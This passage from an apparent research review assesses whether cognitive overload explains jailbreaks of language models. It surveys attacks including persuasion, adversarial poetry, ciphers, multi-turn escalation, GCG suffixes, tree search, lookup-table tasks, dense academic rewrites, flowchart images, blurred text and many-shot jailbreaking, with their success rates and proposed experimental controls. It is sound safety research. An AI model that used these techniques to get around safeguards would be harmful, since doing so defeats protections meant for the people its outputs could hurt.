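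Persuasion works much less often on a broad set of harmful requests. When Franco had an attacker model rewrite each request persuasively, once and without feedback, the success rate was 3.0% on Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1. These rates are far below 51% partly because Meincke and colleagues chose borderline requests and counted partial answers. Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models and did worst, so resistance doesn't improve with every release. However, Franco used a different attacker model against it, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

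### Literary style

Poetry became the best-known attack that changes only a request's style. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, started from 1,200 harmful requests in AILuminate, a standard safety benchmark. They had DeepSeek-R1 turn each request into verse while keeping its meaning, then sent each version once to 25 models from nine companies. Three open-weight models judged the roughly 60,000 replies by majority vote, and people checked 600 of them. The average attack success rate rose from 8.1% for prose to 43.1% for verse. Twenty poems written by the researchers succeeded 62% of the time.

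The effect of verse varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. It raised the rate from 9% to 77% on DeepSeek's V3.1 chat model and from 1.1% to 6.1% on GPT-5. On Claude Haiku 4.5 it lowered the rate from 2.3% to 0.6%, so "universal" in the title is too strong.

Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model resisted the poems best and the largest did worst. If poems worked by exhausting a model's capacity, one might expect the opposite. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the request in a poem. That would resemble GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure to read Base64, and it would mean that the poems did not really test how the small models respond to the harmful request.

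*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) tested which part of a poem matters by removing poetic devices one at a time. The experiments used one open model, Qwen3-14B, on which verse had raised the attack success rate from 10% to 47%. Each device was tested on 30 pairs of poems and prose requests. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 successful poems into failures, and adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers. But in all seven cases, making the prose rhyme had meant replacing words typical of harmful requests. Moving those words from the prose back into the poems changed the outcomes, while swapping neutral words did not.

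These results support mismatched generalisation, since they suggest that refusals depend partly on familiar vocabulary. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that no single device is responsible and that the effects of stylistic irregularities accumulate. The samples are small. The poems were also on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, so even these results do not fully separate the effect of style from that of length.

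*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea beyond poetry with a larger benchmark. DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote AILuminate requests in five styles: a cyberpunk tale, bureaucratic prose, a text that scatters the request in fragments, a scholastic theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. The researchers used the benchmark's 7,047 items to test 31 models. Three judge models voted on each reply, with instructions to call it unsafe if in doubt. The original requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%, ranging from 36.8% for the memoirs to 64.7% for the theological debates.

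A lenient judge can't explain most of that gap, because it would also have counted doubtful replies to the original requests as unsafe. The success rate of the rewritten requests again varied widely between models: 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30% on GPT-5.4 and 73% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

However, each rewritten request also came with an analytical task, such as resolving the theological debate or interpreting the memoir. Galisai and colleagues added these tasks to make the model's goals compete. The benchmark therefore changes style and cognitive load together. Five models appear in both this study and the poetry study, which allows a rough comparison. In the table, the first two columns of results come from Bisconti and colleagues and the last from Galisai and colleagues.

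| Model | Plain requests | Poems | Humanities rewrites with a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.8% | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9% | 23.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 49.6% | 61.5% |

The rewrites with a task did better on all five models, and by a wide margin on the three that resisted poems best. Both the overload theory and the competing-objectives theory predict this result, but the two studies also differed in their styles, judges and rewriting models. Running the benchmark with the same styles but no analytical task would help to separate these explanations.

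### Encoded text

An attacker can also encode a request in Base64 or a cipher. This exploits mismatched generalisation and adds some work, because the model has to decode the text. Base64 was among the more successful early attacks on GPT-4, but Base64 and character-cipher templates almost never worked on the newer models Franco tested.

Experienced attackers still use ciphers, though. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from skilled testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 use ciphers. Some combine several methods. Probably the well-known encodings no longer work on their own, while unfamiliar ones or combinations still do. A collection of successful attacks can't show how often such attempts fail. A model that has to decode its instructions may also answer less accurately.

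### Gradual escalation

In a multi-turn attack, the user begins with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one. No single message looks very bad, and the conversation fills up with the model's own helpful answers, so the attack may work because the model learns from those answers as examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* gives a success rate above 70% for Crescendo, a well-known attack of this kind. *M2S* (2025) cites work in which people attacking over several turns also succeeded more than 70% of the time, against defences that kept automated single-prompt attacks to single-digit success rates. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% for five turns and 35% for one, but five turns also give an attacker more chances to adjust. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed a single try at each dialogue or prompt and still found that dialogues exposed more failures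 than single adversarial prompts with the same aims.

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer conversations work simply because they are longer. It compared escalation with persistence, in which the attacker repeated a refused request with minor changes over a similar number of turns. On GPT-4o, a direct request succeeded 12% of the time, persistence 18% and escalation 71%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 5%, 9% and 44%.

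Persistence fills the conversation with refusals, which may make another refusal more likely, so it isn't a neutral comparison. A second experiment, by Li and colleagues, avoids this problem by putting a series of questions to the model before the harmful request and keeping the number of turns fixed. On Llama 3, the harmful request succeeded 82% of the time when the questions grew steadily more harmful, 46% when they were all mild, and 48% when their harmfulness varied in random order. On Vicuna 7B, an older and weaker model, mild and escalating questions both led to success 96% of the time. The content and order of a conversation can therefore make a large difference at a fixed number of turns, though not on every model.

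The absolute rates should be treated with more caution because they depend on the test conditions. *MT-JailBench* tested foot-in-the-door, the method Li and colleagues used, on GPT-4o. The method scored 87% with its original settings and judge, but 18% when it was limited to ten exchanges and three judges had to agree. On GPT-5, five multi-turn methods scored between 24% and 81% under their original conditions and between 8% and 25% under the stricter ones.

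Newer models seem to resist the older methods better. In *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026), Crescendo and a similar method, Chain of Attack, failed almost completely on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the strict rules of *MT-JailBench*, however, the same two methods had success rates of 18% and 11% on GPT-5. The studies used different test requests, and the results of such attacks also depend on which model writes the questions, so neither study settles how vulnerable GPT-5 is.

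### Automated search and transfer

Some attackers leave the choice of words to a program. With white-box access, the program can look for a string s that maximises

p(compliant opening | request + s)

The attack starts from an arbitrary string, calculates which token changes should make a compliant opening more likely, tries some of them and keeps the best. The result usually looks like gibberish. If safety training is shallow, a compliant opening is often enough for the attack to succeed. The string sets no task and adds few tokens, so it adds the least cognitive load of the attacks covered here.

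Such strings can succeed nearly every time on old models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the best-known search method, GCG, had a 97% success rate on Vicuna with one try per request. But *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B ranging from 23.7% to 88%, and suggests that randomness in the search is a likely reason for the variation.

Attackers targeting a closed model have to rely on strings that transfer from an open one. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, GCG's strings scored 98% on GPT-3.5 but only 13% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. One plausible reason strings transfer is that models trained on similar text with similar refusals end up with similar weaknesses. Vicuna's developers, for instance, trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may be why strings that work on Vicuna so often work on GPT-3.5. A string tuned to one model's weights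 should be less likely to work on a model trained differently.

Attacks written in ordinary language seem to transfer more easily between models. Bisconti and colleagues did not tailor their poems to any particular model, but the poems raised the attack success rate on 24 of the 25 models.

Another kind of search needs no access to the target model's weights. An attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and tries again. In a tree search, it develops several versions at once and drops the weak ones. Tree search was the most effective method in Franco's tests, succeeding on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. The first round of prompts produced just over half of the successes the program recorded on the two Fable models, so later rounds added relatively little.

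Fable 5's lower rate came mostly from returning empty replies more often. Among attempts that got a reply, the three rates were much closer, at 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%. Fable 5 was still the safest of the three against this attack, because an empty reply is harmless.

### The effect of repeated attempts

Because sampling is random, repeating a prompt raises the chance of at least one success, but the gain varies widely. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, strings from a variant of GCG succeeded on 30% of requests to Vicuna with one try and on 91% with the maximum number of tries. On Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose only from 0.9% to 2%.

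Repetition raises the success rate more when a model is slightly unreliable on everything than when it is unreliable on a few topics and reliable on the rest, because the formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − p)^K, applies to each request separately. For example, if each of 100 requests had a 5% chance of success per try, ten tries would succeed on about 40 of them. If ten of the requests had a 50% chance each and the other ninety had a 0.1% chance, the average would still be about 5%, but ten tries would succeed on only about 11.

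Search and multi-turn attacks also involve repeated attempts. X-Teaming, a multi-turn method that restarts with new strategies, scored 57% on GPT-5 in *MT-JailBench* when it had up to 50 exchanges, and 32% when it had ten and could not restart. Some of tree search's advantage over a single persuasive rewrite must likewise come from trying more prompts. A fair comparison would send the plain request just as many times. Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeating the plain request in this way worked very well against Llama 2 7B.

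### Do low-load prompts succeed as often?

On older models, a string of gibberish that adds almost no load has succeeded 97% of the time, so an overloading prompt could do little better. Persuasion and changes of vocabulary also altered the outcome without making the request noticeably harder. Refusals can therefore fail without overload, so a successful jailbreak is not in itself evidence of overload.

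Overload may still contribute. On the same 32 requests to GPT-4, Wei and colleagues succeeded more often when they surrounded the request with unrelated ones than when they encoded it in Base64 or dictated how the reply should begin. This fits the overload theory, but the highest and lowest success rates differ by only seven of the 32 requests. The humanities rewrites also succeeded more often than poems on the models both studies tested.

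Overload attacks have more room to outperform other attacks on the strongest recent models, because fixed templates now almost never work on these models and a single persuasive rewrite succeeded less than 8% of the time in Franco's tests. Franco did not test prompts designed to overload a model, and comparing these rates with an overload attack's success rate in another study would mix the effect of load with differences in requests, judges and numbers of tries. Even on the same model and requests, an overloading prompt might succeed more often because it is unfamiliar, so it should be compared with an equally unfamiliar prompt that requires very little work.

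## Experiments that load the model with extra tasks

Several research groups have concluded that models stop refusing when extra work overloads them. Their attacks often succeed, but most of the prompts also disguise the request or put it in a form that safety training probably never covered, and many of the attacks allow repeated tries. Any of these could also explain the success, so the strength of the evidence for overload depends on which of them the researchers held fixed.

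### Other languages, milder words and puzzles

In the earliest of these studies, Xu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and several small open models on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. They scored the replies with a keyword rule.

The puzzles had the largest effect on ChatGPT. In each one, someone is accused of the harmful act, a court later clears them, and the model has to list ways this could have happened.

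| Model | Plain request | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| Guanaco 7B | 33.3% | 83.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.8% | 68.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.1% | 50.2% |
| MPT 7B Chat | 5.4% | 45.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.2% | 43.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 5.0% |

On a second, smaller test set, ChatGPT went from 31.3% to 84.4%, while Llama 2 7B stayed at 20.0%.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the judge counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Suppose a puzzle requires the model to explain how a pupil accused of copying homework was cleared by their school. If the model answered that the teacher had mixed up two exercise books, that would count as a success, even though it helps nobody copy homework. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that checking for a list of phrases can overstate success. The true rates are probably lower, but the published figures don't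 show by how much.

Milder wording succeeded on 32.3% of the requests to ChatGPT and 21.0% of those to Llama 2 7B. Plain paraphrases, which kept the sensitive words, didn't generally raise the success rate. On Llama 2 7B, swapping a few words worked better than setting a puzzle, although the puzzle is surely more work. The judge is again a problem, because replacing a request's worst word with a pleasant one may make the request harmless.

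For the multilingual tests, Xu and colleagues translated the requests into up to 52 other languages, depending on which ones each model supported. They ranked the languages by how much their word order differs from that of English. On Vicuna, MPT, Guanaco and ChatGPT, attacks tended to succeed more often as this difference grew. Later versions of ChatGPT's models, including GPT-4 Turbo, still complied with requests in Punjabi, Gujarati and Kannada. The pattern fits the overload theory if distant languages are harder for a model to process, but it fits mismatched generalisation equally well, since developers do most of their safety training in English.

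Some of the rise may also come from the scoring. Xu and colleagues machine-translated the replies back into English and searched them for refusal phrases. This method would count a refusal translated into unusual words as a successful attack, along with confused replies such as the bare translations that Nguyen and colleagues later found. Xu and colleagues also checked replies with two models trained to predict which replies people prefer, and ChatGPT's replies scored about as low as known harmful answers. But these models also give low scores to unhelpful text, so garbled replies would have scored low too.

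A test with two-turn conversations is more informative because it varies the order of the languages. In one version, the user asks a harmless question in English, receives a passage from Wikipedia, and then asks the harmful question in another language. The other version swaps the languages, so the harmful question is in English. Both versions require the model to handle two languages and a switch between them. The first version worked, and on Vicuna, Guanaco and one WizardLM model it worked better than the foreign-language question alone. In the second version, the models usually refused.

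This is evidence against load itself as the cause. If the effort of handling an unfamiliar language disabled refusals, some of the effect should have carried over to the English question. Instead, the result depended mostly on the language of the harmful question, as mismatched generalisation predicts. The language switch could still explain the boost from an English first turn, but so could the longer conversation or the example of a helpful answer that this turn adds.

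### Drawing owls under load

Any theory of overload requires that extra tasks harm a model's ordinary work, and Upadhayay and colleagues checked this first. The extra tasks included writing a series of numbers in words, multiplying the numbers, and copying the question in another form. The scored question came last, and they disguised it with irrelevant markers so that the model had to decode it.

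In one test, six models wrote code to draw an owl or a unicorn, with extra tasks added at each level. As the number of tasks grew, the drawings got worse, and some of the code stopped working or used the wrong software package. The researchers judged the drawings by eye. The two Gemini models failed to produce working code for the owl as soon as the question was disguised, before any extra tasks were included.

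In another test, which used 100 questions about science experiments, each extra task on its own lowered the quality scores of Llama 3 70B's answers. The researchers then took 100 questions from a chatbot benchmark and stacked the tasks in six levels. Three judge models compared each answer with the answer to the question alone. Across four models, the drop in scores from one level to the next was statistically significant (t = 3.12, p = 0.005).

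That p-value matches a test on 24 pairs of averages, the number that four models and six steps would give. If that was the test, it includes the step from the bare question to the first level, which added both the disguise and the first extra task. The fall is real, but the disguise may account for part of it.

The wrong answers suggest the same. Llama 3 8B and Gemini 1.0 Pro did badly from the first level, and often answered as if the question were about baking a cake, the example in the prompt, because they had failed to decode the question. GPT-4 did better at the fifth level than at the fourth. At the fifth level, it often wrote out the decoded question without the markers, and so produced fewer irrelevant tokens. It might have improved because the load was lighter or because it now had the question in plain words.

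### Chores before a harmful question

Upadhayay and colleagues then replaced the harmless questions with harmful ones, 232 from the Forbidden Question Set and 100 from JailbreakBench. The table shows how many questions they recorded as broken at each level for three of the models they tested.

| Model and question set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, Forbidden Questions | 213 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 232 of 232 |
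| Llama 3 70B, Forbidden Questions | 62 | 73 | 33 | 23 | 14 | 10 | 215 of 232 |
| GPT-4, Forbidden Questions | 115 | 49 | 21 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 211 of 232 |
| Claude 3 Opus, JailbreakBench | 58 | 19 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 97 of 100 |
| Llama 3 70B, JailbreakBench | 0 | 27 | 22 | 14 | 23 | 6 | 92 of 100 |
| GPT-4, JailbreakBench | 0 | 0 | 42 | 28 | 12 | 8 | 90 of 100 |

The study's curve shows the attack success rate rising with cognitive load, but the rate could not have fallen because it is a running total. The attack program tried a question at the lowest load level, stopped if the judge called the reply unsafe, and otherwise moved up a level. At each level, the researchers counted all the successes so far.

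Suppose the load level made no difference and each try had an independent 20% chance of success. The share of questions broken would still rise from 20% at the first level to 36%, 49%, 59%, 67% and finally 74%, solely because each level adds another try. A plot of these shares against load would look like a strong effect of load.

The program also tried rewordings of each question, five in the published examples, and ran each wording through all six levels before starting the next. Including the original question, that allows up to 36 tries rather than six. With 36 tries, even a 5% chance of success on each would break the model on 84% of questions. Because of the search order, the model may already have resisted a question at level 6 in one wording before a different wording succeeded at level 1, so the table doesn't show the lightest load that breaks a model.

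Repeated tries cannot explain everything in the table, though. The program always starts at the first level, so if all six levels were equally effective, at least a sixth of the successes should come there. For GPT-4 on JailbreakBench, that would be at least 15 of the 90 successes, but there were none at either of the first two levels. Something that changed at the third level made a difference. It may have been the amount of load, but each level also adds a new kind of task, and the kind of task might matter more than the effort it takes.

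The results on the other question set are hard to fit to either account. Against GPT-4, the attack succeeded on 115 of the 232 Forbidden Questions at the level where it never succeeded on JailbreakBench. It then succeeded on none at the fifth level and 17 at the sixth. The lack of successes at the fifth level fits the load theory, since GPT-4 wrote fewer irrelevant tokens there and gave better harmless answers. But the same level produced 12 successes on JailbreakBench.

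The totals also depend on which model judges the replies. GPT-4 judged its own replies to the Forbidden Questions and classed 211 as unsafe. Of those, Claude 3 Haiku classed 165 as unsafe and Llama 3 70B about 136, which would lower the success rate from 91% to 71% or 59%. For Claude 3 Opus, the number of unsafe replies fell from 232 to 229 or 190. No people checked the replies, and some of the reworded questions were harmless because the model that reworded them had softened them.

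The most useful condition missing from the attack experiment is a disguised question with no extra tasks. The researchers included this condition in the drawing test, but they started the attack at the first level of load, so the successes at level 1 could come from the disguise alone.

Upadhayay and colleagues' results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also suggest that the disguise causes the harmful answers. The model decoded the hidden questions and refused them at all six levels of load. The researchers then wrote five new prompts by trial and error, with different extra tasks and a different disguise, and these succeeded on 53 of the 100 JailbreakBench questions. The first new prompt produced 16 harmful answers, even though the model did its extra tasks correctly, including writing a long series of numbers backwards. The overload theory could still be right if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more capacity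 and so needed more load. The result can't settle this because the researchers changed the disguise and the load together.

The abstract of *Working Memory Attack on LLMs* lists the same six models and the same top success rate of 99.99%. It appears to describe the same study under another title, so it should not count as a replication.

### A lookup task of adjustable size

Dong and colleagues came closer to measuring load separately from disguise. Their prompts contain a random table that pairs short codes with characters. The model has to decode one or more nonsense strings with the table before it carries out an instruction. The instruction itself is in plain words, so the attack depends much less on hiding it.

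On the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, this raised the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 1% to 64% when a model judged the responses, and from 6% to 77% when a keyword rule did. On Vicuna 7B, the rate rose from 8% to 78% with the model judge. The attack rarely worked on Llama 2 7B, with success rates between 0% and 6% across two test sets. It is unclear how many tries each request got, because the published algorithm makes one query but a caption describes running the task until the attack succeeds.

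The researchers could make the task bigger in several ways. Adding more strings to decode clearly raised the attack's success rate, while enlarging the table made it go up and down without a steady trend. This is roughly what the overload theory predicts, because adding strings made the task harder, with models decoding much less accurately, while the size of the table had little effect on their accuracy.

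This rise is probably the best evidence for load in any of these studies, but adding strings also makes the model write more text before it reaches the request. If safety training is shallow, the extra text alone would also be expected to cause a rise. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the model copy out an equal amount of text without looking anything up.

Dong and colleagues also broke down the success rate by category of harm for two models, and it ranged from 2% to 90%. Load alone evidently doesn't determine the outcome, since the models still refused almost all requests in some categories when given the same kind of task.

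Dong and colleagues also gave Llama 3 8B harmless instructions after the lookup task, and found little loss in performance. The model's score rose as the table and the number of strings grew, and at some settings it was higher than without the lookup task. They conclude that safety behaviour is more sensitive to a shortage of resources than performance on ordinary tasks is.

This result seems to conflict with the tests by Upadhayay and colleagues, in which harmless answers got steadily worse. Different measures may explain part of the conflict. Dong and colleagues asked a judge only whether the reply addressed the request, while Upadhayay and colleagues scored its quality from 0 to 10, so a mediocre answer would pass the first test but lose points on the second. Upadhayay and colleagues also disguised their questions, so some bad answers may have come from the model misreading the question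 rather than from the load.

Even so, the result from Dong and colleagues fits the overload theory poorly. Psychologists measure load by a drop in performance, and there is no such drop if a model does harmless work as well as before. Safety may suffer before other abilities do, but the lookup task may instead make refusals of every kind less likely. That would also explain the odd improvement on harmless instructions, if Llama 3 8B had been declining some of them before.

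### Requests buried in complicated prose

Other attacks make the request itself hard to process instead of adding separate tasks. In *InfoFlood*, Yadav, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests as dense academic prose. If the target model refused or did not address the request, the program analysed the failure and revised the prompt. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

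On JailbreakBench, the attack succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 68% for the best of five other attacks. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 75% and 69.5%. The advantage was less consistent on 200 requests from a collection of jailbreaks found online. There, the attack succeeded on 63% of requests to GPT-4o, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo it did slightly worse than another attack, at 69.5% compared with 72%.

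Yadav and colleagues attribute this to "information overload", but their prompts have several other features that could produce the same result without it. The rewriting instructions call for the past tense, invented citations of recent research, and a remark that sets ethical questions aside. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already found that the past tense alone could be enough to jailbreak GPT-4o, and the experiments on persuasion suggest that appealing to authority helps too. Yadav and colleagues did not remove these features one at a time, or ask harmless questions in the same prose to see whether the answers got worse.

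Revisions also contributed to the success rate, which rose with the number allowed and levelled off at around ten. Each revision gives the program another try, informed by the last reply.

Most of the successes came from prompts of about 190 to 270 words, and both shorter and longer prompts did worse. If the amount of text alone overloaded the model, the longest prompts should have worked best. A very long prompt may obscure the request so much that the model answers some harmless question instead, which the researchers list as a common failure. They also didn't assign the lengths at random, so requests that needed many revisions may have ended up with unusual lengths.

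Activations in Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the prose works mainly by making harmful requests resemble safe ones, so the model is less likely to refuse them. Yadav and colleagues compared the model's final-layer activations for 50 harmful requests, 50 rewritten ones and 50 safe queries, using cosine distance, which is zero when two sets of activations point in the same direction. The average distance from the safe queries was 0.59 for the plain harmful requests and 0.20 for the rewritten ones. However, the final layer also largely reflects what a model is about to write, so prompts that it is about to answer may have similar activations for that reason alone.

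### Requests drawn as diagrams

*StructBreak* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented harmful requests as pictures of flowcharts. A language model placed each request in an invented setting and split it into a flowchart of about 40 boxes. The target model then received the chart with a harmless-looking instruction to analyse it and answer the question it contained. *StructBreak* tested 100 requests on six commercial and open models that accept images, with up to three tries each.

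| Form of the request | Average success on six models |
|---|---|
| Original text | 27.7% |
| Text in an invented setting | 51.7% |
| The same text shown as an image | 53.0% |
| The same text with an unrelated photograph | 47.8% |
| Flowchart | 92.0% |

Moving the words into an image barely increased success, and a photograph slightly reduced it, so the flowchart's effect doesn't come just from using images or adding extra visual material. The invented setting had already produced a large rise in success without a flowchart.

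Interpreting the absolute success rates calls for some caution. Three of the ten categories of request were legal, financial and health advice, which models often give without any attack, and this may be why more than a quarter of the original requests succeeded. Luo and colleagues also revised their flowcharts until they worked on a test model, whereas the text in an invented setting came from fixed templates. Three of the six targets had served as test models, but this probably made little difference, since the success rates on the other three were still 82%, 90% and 97%.

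Luo and colleagues removed boxes from the charts to test whether complexity made the attack work. Cutting the charts from about 40 boxes to ten or fewer lowered the attack's success rate by 2 to 4 percentage points on four of the models and by 14 on GPT-5, but raised it from 80% to 100% on Claude Sonnet 4. The success rate fell sharply, by 30 to 74 points, only when the charts had five boxes or fewer. That test used a separate set of 30 requests.

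The researchers read this as a threshold for overload, which they put at about 40 on an index of their own:

index = number of connections × log₂(number of boxes)

On GPT-5, the success rate was 43% when the index was at most 20, 58% between 20 and 40, and about 95% at every higher level. A small chart with ten boxes and twelve connections has an index of about 40 (12 × 3.32). GPT-5 could read charts four times as large well enough to answer the question hidden in them, so ten boxes are unlikely to have used up its capacity.

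A simpler explanation is that the flowchart disguises the harmful request. A chart with only a few boxes leaves the request nearly whole, so the model can recognise it, while ten boxes are enough to scatter it. When a model refused during the revisions, the program also disguised sensitive words by replacing them with icons or coded text. The photograph doesn't test this explanation, because the harmful request next to it was still in readable text. A better control would put a harmless 40-box flowchart beside the plain-text request and have the model analyse the chart first.

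### Text that is hard to read

A fairer test of load would keep the request and its wording fixed and make only the processing harder. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, came close to this by turning 770 harmful requests, each inside the same kind of role-play, into images at different resolutions. They also measured how accurately each model transcribed the text. Three models judged the replies, and a person decided the 4% of cases where they disagreed.

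At the lowest resolutions, the models could not read the text and gave no harmful answers. At high resolutions, they read it almost perfectly, and attacks succeeded about as rarely as with ordinary text. Attacks succeeded most often at resolutions in between, where most of the text was still legible. The table gives the peak success rate for five of the ten models, with the share of words each could transcribe.

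| Model | Ordinary text | Peak with images | Words read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 42.9% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 40.8% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B Thinking | 36.7% | 86.2% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% | 99% |

Song and colleagues suggest that deciphering the text takes attention away from checking whether it is safe. Their design supports this better than most, because the prompts have the same words and length at every resolution and add no extra tasks. Picking each model's worst resolution slightly inflates the peaks, but attack success rose and fell in the same way across models, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

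The experiment with blurred text still doesn't isolate the effect of cognitive load. Blurred text is unfamiliar as well as difficult, and safety training may have included very little of it. Misreading could also contribute, since even a model that reads nine words in ten correctly may miss the one that would have triggered a refusal.

Blurring the image raised the attack's success rate from 3.5% to 46.9% on one model and from 8.1% to 64.9% on another. Noise, distortion, mosaic patterns and covering parts of the text raised it only to between 9.5% and 17.8%. If the effort of reading the text is the cause, the success rate should depend on how hard the text is to read, whatever makes it hard. Comparing the different kinds of damage at equal legibility would test this directly.

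### Do larger models need more load?

If extra work can exhaust a model's capacity, larger models should generally take more work to overload. Dong and colleagues report this pattern in the Qwen2.5 family. The attack's success rate reached 100% on the 3-billion-parameter model with two strings to decode, but it took four to reach its peak on the 32-billion-parameter model.

Other results show the opposite, with larger models more vulnerable. In *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*, high-load prompts cut the refusal rate from 21.5% to 4.0% on a DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters, and from 29.2% to 0.6% on the version with 32 billion. The flowcharts of Luo and colleagues succeeded on 82% to 97% of requests to the large models, but on 57% with Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 16% with Llama 3.2 11B. Llama 2 7B, among the smallest and oldest models in these studies, resisted both the lookup task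 and the puzzles. The puzzles succeeded far more often on the larger Llama 2 13B.

Luo and colleagues explain that small models can't follow a complex chart, so they never become overloaded. This may be true, but it lets the theory explain a small model's refusal as well as its failure, which it would attribute to running out of capacity. A simpler explanation is that a model must be able to decode a disguised request before it can answer it, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64. Llama 2 7B's resistance may have more to do with its training. Xu and colleagues found that the Llama 2 models refused far more harmless requests than the other models, including requests to translate into French an innocent question that contained a sensitive phrase.

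### Controls that would isolate load

Researchers could distinguish load from other possible causes with comparisons that mostly need no new technology. The comparisons would all have to use the same model, requests and judge.

| Other explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Disguise | Use the disguised request with no extra tasks, and the plain request with all of them |
| Novelty | Replace hard tasks with equally unusual easy ones, such as copying numbers instead of multiplying them |
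| Length | Have the model read and write the same number of tokens in the easy and hard versions |
| A late answer | Set the same tasks, but have the model do them after it has answered |
| Extra tries | Make the same number of independent tries at every level, without stopping at a success, and give the plain request as many |
| A lenient judge | Have people who don't know the level of load check a sample of the replies |

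In a hypothetical example, a plain request succeeds on 5% of tries. Disguising the request raises this to 40%. Adding a list of numbers for the model to copy raises it to 45%, and having the model multiply the numbers instead, while writing the same amount of text, raises it to 50%. The full attack succeeds ten times as often as the plain request, but of the 45 points it gains, 35 come from the disguise, 5 from adding an extra task, and only 5 from making that task harder.

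None of the studies ran all of these comparisons. Dong and colleagues kept the request in plain words, and Song and colleagues kept its wording and length fixed, but neither study included an unfamiliar version that was easy to process. Upadhayay and colleagues state that they never tried putting the answer before the extra tasks, which would be an easy change to make. If the attack still succeeded in that order, neither overload nor shallow safety training could explain it, and disguise would become the more likely cause.

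Experiments that load a model with extra tasks should also include harmless questions that are about as difficult as the harmful ones. If the extra tasks don't make the answers to the harmless questions worse, supporting the overload theory requires an independent measure of the capacity that only the model's safety behaviour has lost.

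## Experiments that lengthen the context

Some experiments lengthen the prompt without giving the model an extra task. In many-shot jailbreaking, the added text is a series of example dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Other experiments add harmless text, such as textbook-style passages, essays or random words. Harmless text should have little effect if long prompts work because models learn from the examples in them, but it should work almost as well as the dialogues if length dilutes the attention a model gives to the request.

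### Hundreds of examples of compliance

Researchers already knew that a handful of harmful examples could sometimes jailbreak a model. The longer context windows of 2023 made it possible to include hundreds, and in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested whether that would work better. They had a model without safety training write harmful questions and answers, shuffled these, and arranged them as one long dialogue ending with the request they wanted answered. The target model received the dialogue as a single message. The basic attack needs API access, because chat websites don't let users insert invented turns.

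The table shows the share of requests to Claude 2.0 that got a harmful reply.

| Type of request | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples | 205 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or hateful | 0.4% | 3.9% | 28.9% | 39.1% |
| Deceptive | 1.2% | 18.4% | 51.2% | 72.7% |
| Discriminatory | 0.8% | 8.2% | 64.5% | 67.6% |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.0% | 11.7% | 39.8% | 57.4% |

The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rates were still rising at that length. Claude 2.0 was also used to judge the replies, and its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test replies. Another part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. HarmBench's developers had tried other attacks on Claude 2.0, and the best of those succeeded on 2%.

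The choice of examples also mattered. When the final request called for deception, examples of discrimination alone did not work. Examples from every category except deception worked about as well as a mix that included deception. But for most other categories, leaving out the matching examples weakened the attack somewhat. The researchers compared equal numbers of examples, so length is unlikely to explain why the discrimination examples failed.

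### The power law

Anil and colleagues also measured how probable a particular harmful reply was, which can reveal a change long before the model starts to give such replies. They found that this probability follows a power law:

−E[ln P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of the harmful reply, ln is the natural logarithm, E is the average over many requests, and n is the number of examples. The left-hand side gets smaller as the reply becomes more likely. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls as examples accumulate, and K is the lower limit it approaches. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes.

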